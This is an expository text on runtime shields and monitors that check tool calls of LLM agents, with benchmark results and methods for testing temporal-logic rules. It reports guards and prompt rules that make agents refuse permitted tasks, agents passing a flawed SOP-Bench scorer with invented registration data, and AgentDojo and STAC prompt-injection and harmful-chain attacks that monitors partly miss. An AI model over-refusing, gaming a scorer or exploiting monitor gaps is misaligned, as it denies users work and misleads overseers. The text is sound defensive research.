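MENTOR has two ways of influencing the agent. The *prompt shield* returns text that names the broken rule and suggests a call. The *token shield* also changes the probabilities with which the model writes the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It needs access to those probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold. If p is the original probability, the new value is

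- 0, if the token can only lead to an unsafe call;
- p + η · b, if it leads to a progressing call;
- p, otherwise.

The shield then rescales the values to add up to 1. The number b starts at 1 and rises by 1 for each step on which the agent does not make the progressing call. The experiments used η = 0.5. Suppose each tool name is a single token and the distance check is complete, but the model repeats the check with probability 0.8 and books the flight with probability 0.2. The shield raises the probability of booking to 0.7/1.5, or about 47%. If the agent checks the distance again anyway, the probability of booking on the next step becomes 1.2/2, or 60%.

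MENTOR still checks the finished call, because the token shield treats each argument separately and two acceptable arguments can form an unacceptable combination.

### Results on MANTRA and AgentOrca

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three other guards on MANTRA, a benchmark they created. AgentSpec enforces fixed rules, Progent uses a language model to write and update rules during the run, and DynaGuard asks a language model to judge each call. The table shows how often a single run succeeded, averaged over four open-weight agents.

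| MANTRA domain | No guard | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR, prompt shield | MENTOR, token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office IT operations | 56% | 65% | 58% | 36% | 76% | 69% |
| Treating patients in a game | 51% | 48% | 48% | 48% | 72% | 70% |
| Retail | 31% | 39% | 34% | 26% | 48% | 49% |
| Airline | 45% | 51% | 46% | 36% | 65% | 63% |

Companies that use an agent every day also need consistency. The main measure, Pass^5, is the probability that all five runs of a task succeed. An agent whose runs each succeed independently 80% of the time has a Pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 33%. On a slightly smaller set of MANTRA tasks, the average Pass^5 for the same four agents was 32% without a guard, 32% or 33% with AgentSpec (depending on how the researchers generated its rules) and 47% with MENTOR's prompt shield. In the operations domain, however, the strongest open-weight agent, Qwen3.6,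 reached 77% with AgentSpec and 70% with MENTOR, a difference within the margin of error.

The prompt shield also helped commercial models. Pass^5 rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini in the airline domain, but only from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in retail.

AgentOrca tests whether agents follow written operating procedures. This table shows Pass^5 for two of its domains.

| Agent | Bank: no shield | Prompt shield | Token shield | Healthcare: no shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
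|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 76% | 43% | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 80% | 63% | 23% | 92% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33% | 80% | 67% | 15% | 82% | 74% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82% | 90% | 84% | 87% | 92% | 90% |

The weakest agents gained the most, and giving advice in words worked better than changing probabilities for all four agents. On MANTRA, Llama 3.1 did better with the token shield, which raised its Pass^5 from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

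Running MENTOR is cheap. The researchers translated each manual once, using Claude Opus 5 on a subscription that cost 100 dollars a month. Labelling with GPT-4.1 then cost 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per task. In the operations domain, Gemma 4 took 0.64 seconds per proposed call without a guard, 0.75 with the prompt shield and 0.99 with the token shield, compared with 2.6 with DynaGuard and 34 with Progent. The per-call figure understates the token shield's delay per task, because agents using it proposed about twice as many calls per task in that domain.

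### Why refused calls come back

A refusal alone does not indicate what an agent should do next. If the robot's shield rejects "enter" without changing anything else, the state and the learned values stay the same, so the policy proposes "enter" again. A language model may also repeat a refused call, because it chooses each call from the text so far. If the refusal adds no useful information to that text, the same call may still be the most probable one.

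Anand and colleagues found this pattern in many runs. In one task, the user asked for business class on a short flight without an urgent reason. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. In another task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups. Its judge repeatedly gave the same reason for blocking, because it had no access to earlier refusals. The reason was that the agent needed the user's confirmation, which the manual did not require for that task.

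A prompt shield helps only if the agent follows its advice. In one MANTRA task, Llama 3.1 had to treat a patient with low magnesium and tried to serve milk before checking the inventory. With the prompt shield, the model received an instruction to check first, but it made other calls and then tried to serve the milk again. With the token shield, it could not write the call to serve milk before checking, so it checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.

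Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, call the loss of completed tasks the "verifier tax". They report a study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. These figures come from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues ask for replication. The tests of MENTOR suggest that much of this loss comes from refusing calls without offering an alternative.

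### Four other ways to check tool calls

*AgentSpec* (2025) is the simplest of the alternatives. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the amount exceeds a limit, the system asks the user to confirm. A rule can also make the agent re-examine its action. The conditions can refer to earlier calls, so AgentSpec can enforce P1, but it does not work out which call should come next.

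Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, has a language for writing rules about the order of tool calls, with predicates such as "before" and "after". For example, a rule can let the agent read an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer and the order belongs to that customer. A solver checks each proposed call while the model is generating it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and samples another. With commercial models, it has to request the whole call again.

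Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace compliant, meaning some continuation can still satisfy all the rules. A run that ends normally therefore satisfies them all. However, Agent-C can run out of attempts, or end with an error while a required call is still missing. On a customer-service benchmark, it was 100% compliant, and it raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed in compliance with the policy from 71.8% to 75.2%. For the open model Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, this share was 53% with Agent-C, 37% with AgentSpec, 26% without a guard and 10% with DynaGuard.

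Checking that some continuation satisfies the rules is a weaker test than the one the robot's shield applies, which requires that the robot can satisfy them whatever the environment does. With 8 units at the depot, the robot could take the detour and still satisfy H2 if the corridor cleared. The weaker test would allow the detour, but the shield would block it because the corridor might not clear. ContrAgent also uses the weaker test, since it blocks a call only when every continuation would break a contract. For rules such as "authenticate first", the two tests agree because the agent controls everything that determines whether the rule is satisfied.

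ContrAgent's rules can also count calls and limit amounts, for example by allowing at most two transfers or capping refunds at 42 dollars. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on SOPBench, the newer name for the AgentOrca benchmark. In the table, success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

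| Method | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent refuse permitted tasks, especially when there were many rules. With ten or more, success fell to 18%. When the researchers switched to a weaker model and kept the same contracts, safety stayed at 98% with ContrAgent but fell from 94% to 45% with the rules in the prompt. This suggests that a check outside the agent can still work after the policy changes, although ContrAgent's success rate fell from 90% to 68%.

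Soteria makes the agent plan before it acts, as a graph of steps with conditions for each branch. The program verifier Dafny checks that every call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. If a plan cancels a reservation without first checking whether the passenger has already flown, Dafny rejects it, and the agent gets up to eight attempts to repair it. During the run, the plan guides the agent, but the agent may depart from it, so a monitor tests each call. The rules can also require that a value, such as a refund amount, comes from an earlier lookup, so that the agent cannot make it up.

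He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. It had no violations, largely because its monitor enforces the same rules the researchers used to count them. The share of tasks completed without a violation is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, this was 88% for Soteria on airline tasks, compared with 56% for AgentSpec and 52% without a guard. On retail tasks, the figures were 90%, 38% and 47%. Unguarded Opus often looked up everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human, whereas with Soteria the plan specified which change to make.

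The benefit is less certain for smaller models. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini and three planning attempts, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Planning is also expensive in conversations, because the agent makes a new plan after each message. An airline task with Opus cost 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without a guard. But on long tasks that needed only one plan, Soteria cost 43 cents, compared with 97 cents for the unguarded agent.

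The table summarises the systems. The last column compares agents without and with each guard, but the results cannot be ranked across rows because the benchmarks, models and measures differ.

| System | What its rules can express | What it guarantees | Completed tasks, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Conditions on a call and on earlier calls | Its rules run at each trigger; no proof about whole runs | 52% and 56% (airline, Opus 4.6) |
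| Agent-C | Order, arguments, earlier results, database contents | Every permitted call leaves a compliant continuation | 72% and 75% (Sonnet 4.5) |
| ContrAgent | Temporal formulas, counts and limits, separate assumptions | The same trace always gets the same verdict | 91% and 90% (permitted tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Soteria | Order, arguments and the origin of values | The monitor tests every call; Dafny checks whole plans when it can | 52% and 88% (airline, Opus 4.6) |
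| MENTOR | Temporal formulas, arguments, unfinished duties, free-text results | Refuses unsafe calls, if the translation and labels are right | 32% and 47% (all five runs, four open models) |

A guard can guarantee that an agent avoids forbidden calls more strongly than it can guarantee that the agent finishes its duties. For example, no guard can make a booking succeed if the airline's system is down. After 25 calls in the MANTRA tests, MENTOR let the agent end the session even if the task was incomplete. ContrAgent reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end and records a failure if the agent ignores them.

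### Where soft preferences fit

These systems use almost entirely hard rules. A call either passes or fails, and none of the five ranks violations as the hospital ranks S1 and S2. MENTOR's closest feature is the token shield's boost, which makes some permitted calls more likely than others but applies only to unfinished duties. AgentSpec can refer a doubtful call to the user, who then decides the trade-off. Another monitor, Agent Behavioral Contracts, which He and colleagues used for comparison, does distinguish hard from soft rules.

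A company might want its travel agent to prefer trains to flights and morning departures to evening ones, without forbidding flights or evening departures. If the manual stated these preferences as rules, MENTOR would block every evening flight, even when no other seat was left. Without them in the manual, the choice would depend on the language model's tendencies. The shield already determines which calls are safe and which make progress, so it could rank those calls by the company's preferences before suggesting one, as the robot's program does with its permitted actions.

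## Testing the specification and the check

If a formula doesn't express the hospital's rule, a shield can enforce the formula without error and still let the robot do what the hospital meant to forbid. Testing therefore starts with the formula and then moves to the program that enforces it.

### How people misread temporal formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate short English sentences into LTL and LTL formulas into English. All the students had studied LTL in a logic course, and most of the researchers worked in formal methods.

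| Group | Wrong formula for an English sentence | Wrong English for a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas, which the hospital's designers have to do, was harder than reading them. The most common mistake was to leave out an "always" operator (G). Without its G, H1 becomes enter → (clear ∧ Y clear), which restricts only step 0. If the robot waits at step 0, the monitor reports "satisfied" and does not check any later entry.

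In the reading task, half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 in 2022 also misread "until", taking "p until q" to be true even if q never happens. Suppose a designer makes the same mistake and writes "after an alarm, stay out until the reset" as G (alarm → (¬enter U reset)). If staff forget the reset, the monitor reports a breach at the end of the shift, although the robot stayed out the whole time. The designer needed the weak until, W, which doesn't require the reset to happen.

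A common wrong answer was (G red) U ¬red, probably meant to describe a light that stays red for a while and then goes off. The inner "always" (G) requires the light to stay red forever, so it can never go off later. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, but under the usual definition of "until" (U) it is true in one case, when the light is off at the first step.

### How well language models translate rules

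A language model can write the formula instead. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, collected five attempts for each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that general-purpose models can be useful in practice for this task without special training.

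They also report how much extra attempts help. If c of n attempts are correct, the probability that at least one of k attempts picked at random is correct is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct formula in five attempts, this gives 20% for one attempt, 60% for three and 100% for five. The higher figures are useful only if somebody can recognise the correct formula among the others. Disagreement between attempts is a cheap warning that the sentence may be ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake five times.

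*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested translation from English to LTL on 1,475 formulas, most generated at random, with four English wordings for each. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% correctly and GPT-5.5 63%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested. The robot's rules should be easier to translate, since H1 has 7 symbols and the largest formula in the test had 80. However, on 42 simpler formulas from an older benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 still translated only 69% correctly and GPT-5.5 74%. Newer models probably do better.

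Some of the errors were in the English paraphrases. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every model had failed on and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points. A hospital that gets a wrong formula should therefore check its own sentence for mistakes before attributing the error to the model.

Correct syntax is much easier to achieve than correct meaning. In tests of the translation system *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 94% of the formulas were well formed but only 28% had the intended meaning. With the small model Mistral-7B, *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the share of valid formulas from 10% to 93% and the share with the right meaning from 7% to 39%. The survey by Dantas and colleagues reports a similar problem in translating to the planning language PDDL, where 25% to 34% of translations on one benchmark had the right meaning.

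A formula can also have the right operators but the wrong propositions. *GinSign* (2025) tested an earlier system, Lang2LTL, for this error. Lang2LTL got the structure of nearly all formulas right, but when the propositions had to match too, its accuracy fell to 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue, and 39% for a warehouse. In the hospital, a translator might get "within six steps" right but attach it to a signal that the robot has reached the ward, so the check would count S1 as met before anyone has taken the parcel.

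The choice of model to write the specification affects the finished shield. Anand and colleagues ran their MENTOR shield with specifications written by different models. The agent Qwen3 completed 64% of office IT tasks in all three runs with a specification from Claude Opus 5, and 34% with one from Claude Sonnet.

In the system by Bayat and colleagues, fixed grammatical rules translate each formula back into English, and the user must confirm the translation before the system uses the formula. Fixed rules are safer than a model's explanation, which might describe the intended requirement instead of the formula. But a user who misunderstands "until" will also misunderstand "x holds until y holds". Example traces avoid this problem because they contain no temporal words.

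### Three tests for the rules

#### Traces that should pass and traces that should fail

Staff can mark short example traces as acceptable or unacceptable without seeing the formula, and a program can compare their marks with the monitor's verdicts. Greenman and colleagues suggest that asking for one satisfying and one violating trace might have prevented some of the errors in their study. The most useful traces satisfy either the correct formula or a likely mistaken version of it, but not both.

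| Mistake | Faulty formula | Trace that exposes it | Staff | Faulty formula's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "always" | enter → (clear ∧ Y clear) | Wait at step 0, enter an occupied corridor at step 3 | Fail | Pass |
| Missing history | G (enter → clear) | Occupied at step 2, clear and enter at step 3 | Fail | Pass |
| Deadline one step short | G (request → F≤5 delivered) | Delivery 6 steps after the request | Pass | Fail |
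| "And" instead of "implies" | G (request ∧ F≤6 delivered) | A shift with no requests | Pass | Fail |

Both versions accept a delivery after 3 steps, so testing that case would not reveal the third mistake. Tests of a deadline or threshold should therefore include the last acceptable value and the first unacceptable one.

MENTOR automates this kind of test. One language model writes the formulas, a second writes traces from the manual and labels them, and a program reports every disagreement. The first model can contest a label by citing the manual. Anand and colleagues say that agreement provides some evidence that the specification is correct but does not prove it. If both models misread a sentence in the same way, the program finds no disagreement.

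#### Rules that nothing triggers

A trace without any requests satisfies S1. If the ward's computer sends messages labelled "order" but the labelling function looks for "request", S1 will appear to hold however late the parcels are.

For each rule of the form G (a → b), the designers should find one trace in which a and b are both true and another in which a is true and b is false. If they can't produce the first, the rule forbids a altogether, and if they can't produce the second, it forbids nothing. They should also count how often a is true during testing, because a thousand runs in which the robot never proposed entering the corridor provide no evidence about how the shield enforces H1.

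#### Rules that conflict

Suppose the hospital adds two rules: the robot must leave the corridor within one step of a fire alarm, and it must not move while the alarm is sounding. A program that asks whether any trace satisfies both will answer yes, because a trace without an alarm does. The test has to include the situation in which both rules apply:

rule 1 ∧ rule 2 ∧ F (alarm ∧ in corridor).

It also needs the fact that a robot can't leave the corridor without moving. With these additions, no trace satisfies the formula if the alarm lasts longer than one step, so the conflict is visible.

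Twenty rules make 190 pairs, which a program can check quickly if the rules are short. But checking pairs misses conflicts that involve three rules. Any two of "deliver every parcel", "never enter the corridor" and "never take the detour" are compatible, but the robot can't keep all three once a request arrives. Even when some trace satisfies every rule, the environment may be able to stop the robot from producing one, as it could when the hospital made S1 hard alongside H1 and H2. Only solving the game that computes the safe set detects that kind of conflict.

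Automatic checks miss most errors of meaning. In the tests of *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86% of the outputs were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 28% were correct. At least 58% therefore passed every automatic check despite being wrong.

### Learning a specification from data

If staff can recognise a bad run but can't state the rule, a program can try to learn it from examples.

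#### Fitting thresholds

Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, mention several established ways to learn a temporal formula from positive and negative examples, including a search for the best parameters of a fixed template. For the robot, the template could be

G[0,T] (charger ∨ b ≥ c),

with the reserve c unknown. Suppose the lowest charge away from the charger was 3, 4 and 6 units in three runs that staff called acceptable, and 0 and 1 in two that they called too risky. Both c = 2 and c = 3 fit, and nothing in the data favours either.

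The method needs runs labelled acceptable and unacceptable, ideally close to the boundary between the two. If the designers set c to the lowest charge recorded in n acceptable runs, the probability that the next acceptable run under the same conditions falls below c is at most 1/(n + 1). This upper limit is 25% for 3 runs and 1% for 99.

No amount of data reveals a condition that the template leaves out, such as a larger reserve on cold days. Labels based on outcomes are also misleading. Under the assumptions used earlier, a robot that leaves through the corridor with 6 units gets home safely in 97.2% of cases, so 20 such trips have a 57% chance of all ending well. If they do, a program trained on them would classify 6 units as enough, although the worst case requires 7.

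#### Learning a ranking from comparisons

Rahmani and Fu learn preferences from pairs of traces. For each pair, a person says which trace is better, or says that the two are equally good or can't be compared. From these judgments, they learn a *preference automaton*, a finite automaton whose states have ranks, together with a partial order over the ranks. To compare two traces, a program runs both through the automaton and compares the ranks of the final states.

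The learning algorithm works as follows.

1. It groups traces that the person judged equally good and orders the groups by the stated preferences.
2. It builds a tree with one state for every beginning of every trace.
3. It merges states of the tree one pair at a time, and rejects a merger that would force traces of different rank into the same state.

Finding the smallest automaton that fits an arbitrary set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. But the method finds the correct automaton in polynomial time if the sample is *characteristic*. A characteristic sample covers every transition of the true automaton, contains continuations that distinguish its states, and includes enough comparisons to determine the order of the ranks.

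In the test, a simulated bee pollinated tulips, daisies and orchids. The best outcome was to pollinate tulips first and then another kind. Two of the middle outcomes were incomparable. Rahmani and Fu drew 10 random samples of each size and counted how often the method recovered the true automaton.

| Traces in the sample | Each compared with a third of the others | Each compared with half |
|---|---|---|
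| 50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 200 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 400 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 700 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A person would have to make about 10,000 comparisons to judge half of the possible pairs of 200 traces. A computer can generate that many from a known automaton, but ward staff would not do so many by hand. The method also assumes consistent answers, and two nurses may well disagree about the detour. The designers can't check whether their sample is characteristic, because the definition of a characteristic sample refers to the automaton they are trying to find.

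Even a perfect result gives only a ranking of outcomes. The hospital could learn that a late parcel is worse than a detour, but not how many detours are as bad as one late parcel. The robot needs that number to decide what to do when the corridor may or may not clear. If the traces don't record whether a parcel was urgent, the automaton can't account for urgency either.

### Measuring the check

Once the rules are right, the designers can run the robot with and without the shield under the same simulated conditions. Suppose 1,000 deliveries with the shield and 1,000 without it give these results.

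| Measure | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a breach of H1 or H2 | 40 | 0 |
| Completed deliveries | 970 | 930 |
| Deliveries completed without a breach | 935 | 930 |
| Proposals blocked | – | 600 of 12,000 |
| Harmless proposals blocked | – | 60 |

Each measure is misleading by itself. For example, a shield that always makes the robot wait at the charger prevents every breach but also every delivery. Dantas and colleagues recommend the *safe success rate*, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without a violation. Here, the shield lowers this rate from 93.5% to 93.0%, although it prevents all 40 breaches. The hospital should report the safe success rate alongside the violation rate, because a failed delivery usually does less damage than a collision.

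The shield intervenes on 5% of proposals, and 10% of its interventions are unnecessary. It blocks 60 of 11,460 harmless proposals, or about 0.5%. If further training reduced the agent's forbidden proposals from 540 to 60 and the shield still blocked 0.5% of the harmless ones, about half of its interventions would be unnecessary, although the shield hadn't changed. The share of harmless proposals a shield blocks is therefore the better measure for comparing shields across agents.

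The designers also need to define "harmless". If the shield stops the robot from leaving with 6 units, it blocks a trip that would probably have ended well, but the block is correct under a worst-case rule. For H1, the designers can compare the blocked proposal with what was actually in the corridor. For H2, they should check whether the true state and the model justified the block, and report separately how often the trip would have succeeded.

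#### What a thousand clean runs prove

If the true probability of a breach per run is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no breach in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 1,000, the limit is 0.3%. A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day could pass this test and still break a hard rule about once a week. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the hospital would need about 30,000 runs without a breach, or 600 days of deliveries. One breach in 1,000 runs raises the limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

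Runs that share a day, a visitor pattern or a fault are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 runs come from 50 days with 20 deliveries each, and the correlation between breaches on the same day is 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 19 · 0.1 = 2.9, so the test is equivalent to about 345 independent runs, and the limit rises to roughly 0.9%.

The limit applies only to the mix of situations in the test. Suppose the robot breaks a rule on 10% of trips through a crowded corridor and on no other trips, and 1% of the test trips were crowded. The overall rate is 0.1%, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test trips contain no breach. If the hospital then opens a clinic next to the corridor and 30% of trips become crowded, the rate rises to 3%, ten times the limit from the test.

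Designers can prepare for such a change by testing crowded and quiet trips separately. If 1,000 crowded runs show no breach, the limit for crowded trips is 0.3%, even if their share of all trips later changes. Separate testing doesn't cover situations that nobody included, such as a new floor that reflects the camera's light. The hospital should also repeat the tests whenever it replaces the policy.

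### When the benchmark is wrong

The program that counts successes can contain errors too. Anand and colleagues found one in SOP-Bench, a benchmark of written operating procedures. In its patient-intake tasks, the agent looks up facts such as a patient's insurance status and passes them to a registration tool. The benchmark's simulated version of this tool ignores its inputs and returns the stored correct answer for the patient. The scorer checks only the tool's outputs, so an agent can register a patient with invented information and receive full marks.

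Among the unshielded runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's contained a registration that didn't match the lookups. MENTOR's prompt shield blocks such calls, and none of the successful runs that used it had this fault. The benchmark therefore made unshielded agents look better than they were and understated the shield's benefit. Anand and colleagues left it out of their main results. Changing one argument in a correct trace and checking whether the scorer still accepted it would have exposed the error.

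Other benchmarks lack the information that temporal rules need. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs from two security benchmarks through a monitor. AgentDojo contains attacks that hide instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step. The monitor checked five rules, each requiring earlier approval for a risky action, such as deleting data or sending money.

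| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 38%. It is the share of ordinary runs that raise an alarm. Precision, the share of alarms that are justified, also depends on how common attacks are. If 1 run in 100 contains a successful attack and the rest are ordinary, the precision is

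0.701 / (0.701 + 99 · 0.293) ≈ 2.4%,

or about one justified alarm in 42. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could select runs for human review but should not block actions.

The main cause is a missing trigger of the kind described above. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything, and none of the 6,899 runs contains an approval. The rule "no transfer without approval" therefore flags every transfer. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97% of successful attacks but also flagged 79% of ordinary runs. By contrast, in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs.

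A more specific rule, which flagged only transfers to a payee who had not appeared in earlier account data, did better. It reduced the share of ordinary banking runs with an alarm from 44% to 24% (11 runs to 6), while detection fell from 79% to 70%. These figures compare single rules, and the alarm rates are based on only 25 runs.

Kekatos and colleagues also found a labelling error. Their program recognised approvals by searching tool names for fragments such as "ack", which also matched tools for the messaging service Slack. Fixing this and making a second correction raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the alarm rate on ordinary runs from 31.7% to 29.3%. For STAC, three other monitoring programs flagged the same number of chains as the first. That makes a bug in the monitor unlikely, but all four used the same labels and the same rule, so their agreement is not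 evidence that the labels or the rule are right.

In the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. An alarm at the call is early enough for a shield that checks proposed calls, but too late for a monitor that reads only completed ones. Like any replay, the study can't show how the agents would have reacted to a refusal.

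### Tracing a failure to its source

When the robot fails, staff can replay the log and check one part at a time. They first compare the labels with what happened, for instance in the ceiling camera's footage. If the labels are right, they compare the formula's verdict with their own judgement. If the verdict is also right, they check whether the model allows every step in the log. If the run passes all three tests, the likely cause is the ranking or the timing, and staff can tell which from the log's timestamps.

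| Source | What staff might observe | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The robot enters while someone stands behind a trolley, and the log shows "clear" twice | Compare the logged labels with the camera images |
| Label | S1 never reports a breach, although nurses complain about late parcels | Count how often *request* was true |
| Formula | The labels are right and the monitor reports no breach, but staff call the run unacceptable | Run the monitor on the correct labels, then look for a missing "always", a wrong deadline or a wrong proposition |
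| Formula | The shield permits no action as soon as an alarm sounds | Test the rules together with the alarm as a trigger |
| Environment model | The battery runs flat although the shield approved every action | Look for a step that the model excludes, such as a loss of 2 units |
| Environment model | The shield keeps the robot at the depot on days when every trip would have been safe | Compare the assumed worst case with recorded trips |
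| Ranking | The robot takes the noisy detour to avoid a tiny risk of lateness | Recompute the choice with the logged risks, weights and thresholds |
| Ranking | The robot waits until the parcel is late and never takes the detour | Check whether the ranking counts only breaches at the next step |
| Timing | The verdict is correct, but its timestamp is later than the action's | Compare the times of the proposal, the verdict and the action |
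| Timing | The corridor was clear in the latest image but occupied when the robot moved | Compare the time of the image with the time of entry |
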